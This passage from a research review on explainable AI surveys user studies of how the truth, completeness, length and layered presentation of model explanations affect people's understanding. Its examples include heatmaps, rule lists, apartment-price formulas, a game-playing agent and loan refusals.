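### "Be Sound", "Be Complete", "But Don't Overwhelm"

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, turned these findings into three principles for designers. An explanation should not present a model as simpler than it is, should not omit important information about it, and should be something people can understand and will pay attention to. The emphasis on soundness is a little surprising, because the 2013 paper had advised designers to reduce soundness and keep completeness if users found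 full explanations too much effort. The 2015 paper recommends as much soundness as is practical, partly because people had distrusted the least sound explanations.

It is less clear whether untrue explanations generally reduce trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations with low fidelity to the model lowered trust in a moderately accurate system, while faithful ones did not. Both kinds lowered trust in a highly accurate system.

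The three principles can conflict, because making an explanation easier to follow often makes it less sound or less complete. Kulesza and colleagues preferred to resolve this by simplifying the model itself. They built a program that sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders by the words they contain, and found that it was no more accurate with 50 words than with ten. They therefore started it with ten, few enough for an explanation to show in full. This approach is attractive when a small model works as well as a large one.

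They tested the program with 77 people. One group saw explanations and could correct them, for example by adding words or changing a word's importance. The other group could only move messages to the right folder. After half an hour, the first group scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked (15.8 points against 10.4, out of 24), and the researchers found no evidence that it felt like more work.

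Part of this gain may come from the test, because the first group could consult a list of important words while answering. The gain was also uneven. People with explanations did much better at recognising words whose influence was not obvious (6.8 against 2.8 out of 8), but they averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size, which the explanations also covered.

Above all, the test compared a whole package with no explanations, so it does not show what soundness contributed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, which followed the same principles to explain a game-playing agent, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) describe this test's comparison group as having had "less sound/complete explanations", but that group had none.

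### Changing only the truth of an explanation

An experiment that isolates soundness needs explanations that differ in truth but look alike and take the same effort to read. The 2026 experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used jagged curves for this purpose. Each curve had 200 points, with one added bump covering 30 of them. A simulated AI put the curve in class A if the bump went up and in class B if it went down. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so the bump was hard to find without help.

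The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured band over the part of the curve that had determined the class. The researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, so they knew where the band belonged. To make the explanation less correct, they shifted the band left or right so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump and part of the curve beside it, without changing its overall appearance.

Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness throughout. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. The heatmap showed where the bump was but not which way it went, so it didn't reveal the answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

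| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Moving the band by about nine of the 200 points reduced the explanations' correctness to 70% and removed most of the benefit. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower than with fully correct explanations (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). It was also clearly lower, by 8.1 points, than with explanations that were 85% correct.

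The paper concludes from the other two steps that greater correctness does not always help readers. From 55% to 70% correctness, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a gain of ten points or more. Improving an explanation method over that range could therefore raise its correctness score without helping anyone. From 85% to 100%, the estimated gain in accuracy was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 15.

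The researchers see signs of a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which explanations stop working. A steady decline until people are only guessing would fit the results equally well, because the two upper drops were similar in size (6.6 and 8.1 points) and people's accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing, with little room to fall further. With an easier rule, people might have tolerated less accurate heatmaps, and the flat part of the curve would have started lower.

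### Why true explanations failed many readers

The 51 people who saw fully correct explanations got 69% of their predictions right on average, but 23 of them got at least 80% right, while many of the others were close to guessing. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. More correct explanations increased the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than helping everyone a little.

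The materials may have caused some of the failures. The researchers added noise to every heatmap, including the fully correct ones, to make it look realistic, and the random movement of a curve could partly hide its bump. Even someone who knew the rule might have made a few mistakes. But the noise doesn't explain why one group did so much better than another with the same explanations.

A more likely reason is that the heatmap showed which part of a curve mattered, but people had to work out for themselves that the direction of the bump decided the class. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across all four levels described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath.

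Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, observed a similar mistake when they asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output, such as whether it would call a wine high or low quality. Some students saw importance scores, which showed how much each of five features mattered but not in which direction. Some of these students looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine itself, using rules such as a wine being "type 1" if vinegar taint is more important than alcohol. This is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. Others became confused and stopped using the explanation.

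When the scores also showed direction, every student settled on adding up the bars for each side. This suggests that a clearer format can prevent misreadings. But the sum of such scores largely reveals the output, so a student could predict well by adding them up and still know little about how the AI judges wine.

With the curves, too, successful prediction didn't always mean understanding. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or may have found it hard to put into words.

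Because everyone in the experiment received some explanation, it can't show whether the misplaced heatmaps were merely useless or did actual harm. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, included people without explanations in an experiment on recognising three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always right, but some of its explanations described features of the wrong style. These are the results when 160 people later classified buildings without help:

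| Earlier help | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 51.3% |
| correct advice only | 65.4% |
| correct advice, true explanation | 72.5% |
| correct advice, false explanation | 63.3% |

Spitzer and colleagues describe a misinformation effect, but the difference between true and false explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and people with false explanations did about as well as those with advice alone. There is stronger evidence that false explanations harmed people's descriptions of the styles, which were significantly worse than after advice alone (54.6% against 62.4%). The experiment bears only indirectly on soundness, though, because a "true" explanation was one that described the building's style correctly, whether or not it reflected how the AI had reached its answer.

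### What soundness is worth to a reader

The 2013 and 2026 results both support the view that a truer explanation can help, other things being equal. The recommender study's evidence comes from comparing two groups of four, and the truer explanation was also harder to read. The 2026 experiment removed that complication and had enough people to detect the benefit, so it gives good reason not to treat "completeness is more important than soundness" as permission to simplify explanations with false statements.

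But soundness alone did not produce understanding. In the 2026 experiment, it gave people a chance to discover the rule, and fewer than half reached 80% accuracy. In the recommender study, participants seldom looked at the flowchart, but half of those who referred to it then described the recommendation process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. A minimal sufficient reason is more like the heatmap than the flowchart, because it identifies what was decisive in one case without stating the general rule, so readers who want to predict other cases may need the general rule as well.

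A formal guarantee of soundness is valuable partly because readers are poor at noticing when an explanation is unsound and usually can't check for themselves. Participants distrusted the one-feature rule because it looked too simple to be true. The misplaced heatmaps looked just like the correct ones. Higher ratings went with better predictions only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlation was weak to moderate (.28 to .43).

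The 2026 results suggest that they could gain a lot from that check if they would otherwise receive an explanation that is wrong about a third of what matters, but nobody yet knows whether they would gain anything if that explanation were already nearly right. Percentages of overlap also can't be converted into formal guarantees, which either hold or fail. An explanation can fail because one rare combination of features would change the output, yet a reader may learn as much from it as from one that passes.

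## Rule lists and house prices: how size and repetition affect readers

The heatmap experiment varied how true an explanation was but kept its length fixed. Two earlier groups of researchers gave people true explanations and varied how much there was to read. Their experiments come closer to testing whether brevity itself helps people, although neither group used formally minimal explanations.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

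Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, gave people a list of if-then rules, a few facts about an alien and a recommended meal, and asked whether the meal agreed with the rules. In parallel experiments, the aliens had symptoms and the rules recommended medicines. Because the aliens were fictional, participants had to use the rules instead of prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a machine learning program.

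They studied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments:

- Size: the list had two, six or ten lines, and each recommendation had two or five terms.
- New concepts: the list used between one and five invented concepts. In one example, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing, and another rule gave the foods for windy weekends.
- Repetition: each condition appeared between one and five times in the list.

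In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments with slightly different lists and added two tasks. In the forward simulation task, participants chose the meal or medicine themselves. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation.

The participants, 600 in 2018 and 900 in 2019, came from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second. The table gives the estimated extra seconds that people needed for a correct answer:

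| Change to the list | 2018, medicines / meals | 2019, medicines / meals |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 3.3 / 3.8 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
| one more term in each recommendation | 1.7 / 1.3 | 2.4 / 1.6 |
| one more new concept | 4.6 / 8.4 | 6.0 / 5.9 |
| concepts defined on separate lines | 11.8 / 15.3 | 13.0 / 7.9 |
| each condition appears once more | 2.1 / 2.4 | 1.9 / 0.9 |

In both 2018 and 2019, adding a concept slowed readers more than adding a line, term or repetition. Over the whole range tested in 2019, new concepts added about 20 seconds and greater length about ten. Extra lines slowed readers much more in 2018 than in 2019, when their effect was significant in only one of the two settings.

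Accuracy hardly changed as explanations became more complex. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on it. In the medicine setting of the 2018 study, longer lists significantly lowered accuracy, while additional concepts significantly raised it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that difficult material sometimes makes people think more carefully. The instructions probably also mattered, because people who had to be accurate could spend longer on a difficult list instead of getting it wrong. When Lage and colleagues imposed time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply.

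The results may not apply to the readers who struggle most. Only about 40% of the recruits in the 2019 study stayed in the analysis, and nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Many of them were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard.

### Is repetition the same as redundancy?

Repetition was one of the less burdensome kinds of complexity. In the 2018 study, each extra appearance of the conditions added about two seconds to response times, although only the result for meals remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. It also lowered people's ratings of the explanation by about as much as an extra line did. In the 2019 study, repetition had no significant effect on time or ratings, but those estimates are imprecise, and a two-second delay would fit both studies. Lage and colleagues advise designers to worry more about length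 and new concepts than about repeated conditions.

A condition can be repeated without being formally redundant. For example, "raining" might appear in five rules and be necessary in every one. Repetition probably slows people down because more rules look as if they might apply. Neither study compared explanations with and without a formally redundant condition.

Participants answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the list spelled out a long phrase wherever it applied than when it defined a new concept, such as "windy", once and then used the word. The researchers had predicted the opposite. One possible reason is that a reader can find the answer on a single long line, without looking up one line to understand another. Removing repetition can therefore make an explanation slower to use. The clustered plant explanations, which listed "water or mud" without naming a category, avoided this problem.

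These figures also give a rough idea of how much time a minimal explanation could save. A minimal sufficient reason is a single rule, so removing one or two conditions from it would probably save a few seconds at most. Leaving out all the rules that don't apply to the case would save more, but someone who had seen only the original rule could not have answered the counterfactual questions, because the changed fact always made a different rule apply. Even with the full list, people were slower and less accurate on these questions than in forward simulation.

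### A price formula, shown or hidden

The alien rules were artificial, and every participant could see them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a more familiar task and also tested people who saw no explanation. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up contributions from an apartment's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

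One version of the formula used only those two features, and the other used six more, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

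The team ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total:

| Experiment | People | Main feature | Did seeing the formula affect how well people corrected a serious mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | yes, they corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | prices reduced to typical US levels | yes, they corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | people made their own estimates first | no significant difference |
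| 4 | 800 | some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | they corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The first two experiments each had four groups that used a model and a fifth that had none, with about 250 people per group in the first experiment and 150 in the second. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, which is unsurprising because they needed only two multiplications and some addition. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in both experiments.

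The eight-feature formula was a sound and complete explanation of the model, so an explanation can have both properties and still leave readers worse at forward simulation than no explanation. This limits what one can conclude from the music recommender study, where more complete explanations went with better understanding. A complete explanation seems to help only if people can use it.

Predicting the model's prices well did not lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price. Those who saw the small formula followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden.

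### Why people missed the mistake

The formula raised the predicted price for each extra bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms an apartment had. The researchers exploited this by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two additional bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price, far more than they were plausibly worth. People who saw the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who didn't.

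Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed this to information overload: the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before giving their own, and those who saw the small formula guessed that inflated price more accurately. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, which gave them a chance to notice the extra bathrooms first.

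In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's price, but those who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the harm. Some participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than the others.

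"Overload" may be the wrong word, though. If the amount of information were the problem, people should have noticed fewer mistakes with eight features than with two, but the number of features made little difference. That is why the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula. Perhaps any visible calculation distracts people, or perhaps a price looks more justified when they can see how it was calculated. The warning to take the unusual layout into account could have helped in either case, so it doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

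This matters for formal explanations because they also direct readers' attention to what the model used. With the two-feature formula, a minimal reason for the inflated price would be "three bathrooms, 726 square feet". It would be sound and contain nothing redundant, but it would omit the single bedroom, which readers needed to notice. A shorter explanation would not help, because the mistake came from ignoring the number of bedrooms.

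The formula could still help someone looking for errors. The researchers had used it to work out which apartments the model would overprice. They note that they tested only one kind of model in one domain, and that people may have distrusted a formula that used only two of the eight facts on the screen. The 2021 version of the paper, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, has the same title and main conclusions.

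### When people prefer the longer explanation

In studies so far, smaller explanations have mostly helped people work faster and predict a model's output, but people's preferences are less consistent. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. A model is more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. For example, a model that predicts the most common outcome for everyone is very easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

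Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules from four subject areas. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the areas people weakly preferred longer ones. They relate this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a combination of facts as more likely than one of those facts alone. An added condition can make a rule sound better informed, even though it can never make the rule cover more cases.

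If so, a redundant condition might make an explanation more convincing without making it truer. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which were most convincing could then keep redundant conditions. The study doesn't establish this, however, because a longer rule can also contain relevant information that a shorter one lacks.

Psychologists have also found both kinds of preference. In Lombrozo's 2007 work on diseases, people favoured a single cause over a combination. By contrast, Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, cite 2017 work by Zemla and colleagues suggesting that gaps make a causal explanation seem less valuable and that its level of detail may affect whether people find it adequate.

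These findings may be compatible, because an explanation can have few causes but many steps connecting them to the effect. For example, someone might want an explanation that names only one disease but includes every step by which it produces a symptom. That would fit the ratings of logical proofs, where readers disliked repetition but wanted the rules that connected the facts. Wilson and Marsh also describe a study by Rottman and Keil in which people considered information about how something worked more important if the explanation elaborated on it. This did not hold for filler.

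Wilson and Marsh repeated Rozenblit and Keil's zipper test with 51 students. As in the original test, the students rated their own understanding of such devices lower after trying to write explanations of them. The ratings fell further when a student's explanation contained fewer causal links or when the student felt that it lacked important parts. Whether students thought they had included the small details did not significantly predict the change. People may therefore judge an explanation mainly by whether its main parts are there, in which case minor details could be removed. But these students were explaining devices from memory, and the result may not apply to people reading an explanation of something like a loan refusal.

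Liking an explanation can also have drawbacks. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of systems that advise doctors, in which Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short or absent explanations avoided this but reduced trust. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the small formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people whose eight-feature model was hidden, but they followed its predictions no more closely.

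### Is there a best amount of detail?

More recent work has looked for a compromise between short and long explanations. In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit-risk predictions. The explanations mentioned one, two or three features and took one of three forms:

- a plain reason ("because of X, the prediction is P")
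- a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have altered the prediction
- a more complicated statement that the prediction would stay the same even if certain facts were different

People rated the one-feature explanations understandable less than 75% of the time, compared with more than 80% for those with two or three features. Two features did slightly better than three. But people wanted more detail than two features gave. They rated one feature detailed enough only about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three.

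Liedeker and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" at medium complexity, but this depends on the form of the explanation. Plain reasons, which minimal sufficient reasons most resemble, became more understandable with every added feature, while the most complicated form became less understandable. The study tested no more than three features, though, so it provides little evidence about explanations with ten or twelve conditions. The participants also reported fairly high experience with machine learning, and the researchers measured only their opinions of the explanations.

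The form of an explanation also affected people's impressions in another experiment on loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). Participants reported understanding counterfactual explanations significantly less well than explanations that listed important features. In written comments, 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, while six called counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. Lay users may therefore find rules attractive, but this evidence also comes from people's impressions.

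In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested performance instead, by having 340 people predict an AI's outputs and choose changes that would alter them. Some saw a decision tree, some saw weights to multiply by each feature's value, and some saw both. The weights helped most with judging wine, where each feature had a fairly steady effect, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. How easy an explanation is to use therefore depends on whether its form suits the model, as well as on how many conditions or terms it has.

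As in the alien experiments, people did worse on the counterfactual task than on forward simulation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that people predicted the AI less accurately when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it, but having to recall the weights did not make them less accurate. A shorter rule might therefore help most when an applicant hears it over the telephone and has to remember it.

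## A game-playing agent and a training-data report: all at once or in steps

In the experiments with rule lists and price formulas, people got the whole explanation at once. A designer can also show part of a long explanation first and keep the rest for later or for anyone who asks. If this works, a complete explanation doesn't have to burden people. An experiment with a game-playing agent shows what can happen when people get everything at once, and a study of training-data reports tested giving information in steps.

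### A tank with four targets

Anderson and colleagues explained a game-playing agent to 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They followed Kulesza's advice to be sound and complete without overwhelming people. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quadrants. At each decision, it had to attack an object, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city, in one of the quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged.

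Over 30,000 practice games, the agent had learned to predict how many points each attack would eventually bring. It made six separate predictions, for example one for destroying enemy forts and one for damaging friendly forts, and added them up:

*Q(a) = Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + ... + Q₆(a),*

where Q(a) is the predicted total for attack a. It then chose the attack with the highest total.

The researchers prepared two kinds of explanation. *Reward bars* showed the six predictions for each of the four possible attacks, 24 bars in all. *Saliency maps* were copies of the game map with brighter colours on the objects that mattered most to a prediction. A program made them by changing one fact at a time, such as an object's size or health, and recording how much the prediction changed. One group saw the maps, one saw the bars, one saw both ("everything") and one saw neither, with about 30 people in each.

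All participants went through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure the participants' mental models.

### Better descriptions and more effort

The "everything" group described the agent significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.005), while neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both kinds, but showing that two explanations are better than one would take a direct comparison of the "everything" group with the groups that saw only one. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw the bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012),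 while the benefit of the maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

The explanations also affected which details people noticed:

| What people noticed about the agent | Number who mentioned it | How many of them saw the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| it tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| it takes future points into account | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
| it is too worried about harming allies | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
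| it behaves differently when close to destruction | 15 | 10 saw saliency maps |

Half of all participants saw the bars and about half saw the maps, so 9 out of 13 and 10 out of 15 could easily be due to chance. The other two results are more convincing. The agent's excessive worry was a flaw in its predictions. It had sometimes attacked allies at random during training, and it kept predicting heavy penalties for this even when it was attacking enemies. Only people who saw the bars noticed this, which is a good reason to show them.

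However, people who saw the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007). In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the same experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that, when justifying their predictions, the group with only the bars referred to the current game map less often than the other groups did. Something similar may have happened with the apartment prices, where people who saw the formula tended to miss the unusual number of bathrooms.

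The "everything" group made little visible use of the maps. Many participants predicted the agent's next move by imagining what its next explanation would look like. When people in the "everything" group did this, 91% of the explanations they imagined involved only the reward bars.

### Where "everything" did worst

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the "everything" group predicted least accurately and the group without explanations most accurately. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. At decision 6, one participant in the "everything" group considered the tank's own health, which objects were enemies and a tendency to attack healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target. A participant without explanations correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health.

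Overload may not be the whole reason. Participants earned credit in the researchers' scoring scheme for saying that the agent prefers large, healthy targets. The person with every explanation had therefore learned something generally true, but decision 6 seems to have been an exception, so a better mental model could have led to a worse prediction.

The pattern could also be partly chance. If explanations made no difference, the group without explanations would come first and the "everything" group last at about one decision in twelve. That result would occur at three or more of the 14 decisions roughly 10% of the time. At other decisions, explanations seemed to help. Both groups with reward bars did best at the three decisions involving an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless it was the only enemy.

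In the 2019 paper, the "everything" group, which had both the maps and the bars, took longer at every decision than expected from adding the delays for each. For example, if a decision took three minutes without explanations, four with the maps and five with the bars, adding the delays would give six minutes with both. The group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Combining the explanations seemed to slow people further, perhaps because they had to work out how the maps and bars fitted together.

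But the "everything" group had four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only maps had one. The 2020 account notes this difference and treats the original sum as a lower bound, since it is based on people reading a single row. Reading more rows would have taken more time anyway. The experiment therefore shows that the full display was slow to use, but not that two explanations take longer together than separately.

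For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand, so that people can skip them when a decision is easy. They didn't test this; each group's display stayed the same throughout.

### What a reader sees first

Designers call this approach *progressive disclosure*, or layered disclosure. Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, defines it as showing the most important options first and specialised ones only when a user asks for them. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026), researchers plan to explain a review classifier in steps. Users would first see a short summary in plain language. They could then open the passages that influenced the result and, after that, a ranking of the features. The researchers have not yet evaluated this design.

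A lender could explain the refusal from the start of this report in the same way:

1. The applicant first reads that two missed payments and high debt guarantee refusal.
2. A link marked "Other reasons that would have led to refusal" opens the second minimal reason, which combines missed payments, low savings and a middling income.
3. A further link opens the whole score sheet, with the points and the pass mark.

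Someone who stops after the first step won't know how far they are from the pass mark, and may still pay off the debt and expect approval. The second link therefore needs a label that gives people a reason to open it, which "More details" would not do.

Nielsen cites four decades of evidence that novices learn faster and make fewer mistakes with this pattern. But explanations differ from software menus because hiding a reason can change what people conclude from the reasons they see, whereas the "print" button does the same thing when a rarely used print setting is hidden.

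Many people may never get past the first layer, so it should make sense alone. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends layers partly because its researchers observed that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". Adding only a note about what the first layer omits may not satisfy people. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), such a note made one kind of explanation seem less detailed, while a guided conversation that supplied more information reversed this effect.

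The layers can also run from the general to the particular. *Incremental XAI* (2024) gives people factors that apply to typical cases, then a few additions for special cases. In user studies, people remembered these explanations better than separate explanations of individual cases. This order suits a reader who wants to predict what the system will do, but a reader who stops early will apply the general rule to the exceptions, which is much the same mistake as the one at decision 6 of the tank game.

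### A report on training data

Anik and Bunt (2026) tested layering directly in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*. Their explanations described the data behind an AI system, such as how it was collected, what it contained and its intended uses. The study had 32 participants and crossed level of detail (a summary or a detailed version of the same core content) with presentation (all at once or in parts that readers opened on demand).

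Participants used the explanations to list a system's advantages and disadvantages, and the researchers judged how accurate these critiques were. They also interviewed the participants and collected ratings of trust, fairness, understanding, learning and cognitive load.

Detailed explanations led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding than summaries did. They also increased cognitive load, but people preferred them anyway. People felt that they learned more with progressive disclosure, but it did not effectively reduce the load, possibly because the load was not very high to begin with. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report an average load of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for detailed explanations. Progressive disclosure might help more with something as demanding as the tank game's 24 bars, but this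 study can't show that.

Anik's portfolio page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a more favourable account of layers. In that account, people who opened detailed information in steps wrote the best critiques, took in considerably more material and reported about as much load as people with summaries. People preferred summaries and found them comfortable, but did not evaluate the system better with them. The conference publication contradicts the page on load and preference, and it deserves more weight. According to the page, each person also saw only one of the four versions, which would mean about eight people per version, too few to establish that one combination was best.

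The two accounts disagree about which version people liked, but neither gives a reason to treat liking an explanation as evidence of understanding it. In the companion paper, Anik and Bunt warn that detailed explanations may have made people overestimate what they knew. Participants read some parts and overlooked others, so they could feel well informed after reading selectively. Summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which might be the more appropriate reaction to a short account of a large dataset.

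The critiques are not a reliable measure of understanding either. Participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts, which made accuracy hard to judge. Someone can also name a plausible weakness of a system without understanding much about it. A question with a definite answer, such as whether the data covered a particular group, would have been easier to score.

### Adding one explanation after another

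Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, also compared showing explanations in sequence with showing them together. The three charts showed the effect of changing one feature, the overall importance of each feature, and each feature's contribution to a single prediction. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (p = 0.38). But with 20 people, half of them experts, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference.

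A study of data science practitioners offers a closer look at what people gain and lose as explanations accumulate. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, asked 30 of them to judge whether a model had correctly predicted kidney injury in each of 12 hospital patients. Half of the predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants answered three times:

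1. First they saw how each feature had moved the prediction.
2. Then they also saw how the prediction would change if the most important feature had a different value.
3. Finally they saw a similar chart for another feature and a second set of contribution scores.

Correct answers rose from 52% at the first step to 66% at the third, partly because fewer people answered "I don't know". Wrong answers also fell, from 35% to 29%. But accuracy dropped for one patient when the second explanation appeared, and for another at the third step.

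Of the 19 participants who described benefits, 18 mentioned getting more information and 13 mentioned understanding the model better. Of the 21 who described problems, 15 mentioned cognitive load, seven said that extra explanations could distract from the most important factors, and four thought they could add uncertainty. The participants work with models or study them, so lay users might well find the same charts harder.

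The study doesn't show that explaining in steps is better than using a single display, because no participant saw all the explanations at once. Participants also had two chances to reconsider each answer, which could have helped by itself. Despite the word "interactive" in the title, everyone followed a fixed sequence and could not choose what to open.

### What order and timing can change

Completeness and brevity conflict less when only the first screen has to be short and the explanation as a whole has to be complete. A reader with an easy case can then stop early. This could make complete explanations less demanding, although the training-data study, the most direct test here, found no reliable reduction in load.

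Changing the order doesn't fix false or useless content. A misplaced heatmap is still wrong on the third screen, where fewer people will notice the error. A chart that nobody uses still takes time to open and dismiss. Formal methods can catch false guarantees and redundant conditions, but they can't determine whether a removed condition, such as the applicant's rented home, should appear in a later layer.

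## Loan decisions: what people wrongly infer from a short explanation

The letter to the refused borrower was short and true: "You missed two payments and your debt is high, and we refuse every application with those two features." A reader might still draw any of these conclusions, none of which the letter supports:

| Conclusion | What the score sheet shows |
|---|---|
| "The other five features don't matter." | They are worth up to 45 points, and even someone with no missed payments and low debt needs five of those points. |
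| "If I pay off the debt, I'll get the loan." | The score would rise to 45, still 15 short. |
| "If I fix both problems, I'll get the loan." | The score would rise to 75, but a new job with much lower pay could cost 16 points and leave it at 59. |
| "These two features hurt me most." | This happens to be true, but an equally valid letter could name missed payments, low savings and a middling income, and leave out the debt that cost 25 points. |
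| "People without this combination get loans." | The lender also refuses everyone with missed payments, low savings and a middling income, whatever their debt. |

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give an example like the third one. A woman follows advice to raise her income and lower her debt, but changes jobs along the way because nobody told her that time in the job counted. They also describe problems that a simple score sheet doesn't have. A more complex model might score applicants with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so someone trying to improve could overshoot. The lender might retrain the model before the applicant returns. And a change that is enough to get a loan might only get her an expensive one. Barocas and colleagues are writing about counterfactuals and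 lists of main reasons, but these, like minimal sufficient reasons, name a few features and leave out the rest.

### Recognising what an explanation leaves out

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested what people actually conclude from explanations. Its 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. They saw explanations of a health model rather than a lending model. It used seven features, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The researchers used only simple models (a decision tree or a weighted sum of features) so that they could ensure every explanation was true. Participants' mistakes therefore came from how they read the explanations.

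Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different patient and disease:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's result would change if two features varied
- a counterfactual, giving the smallest change in glucose and BMI that would alter the result
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree diagram

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information in the explanation. The other was about something the explanation didn't establish, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the counterfactual, for example, the second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features. Participants couldn't infer this from the counterfactual, because the smallest change that alters a result need not involve the features that contributed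 most to it.

| Explanation | Correct about stated information | Correct about unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| the model itself | 50% | about 27% |

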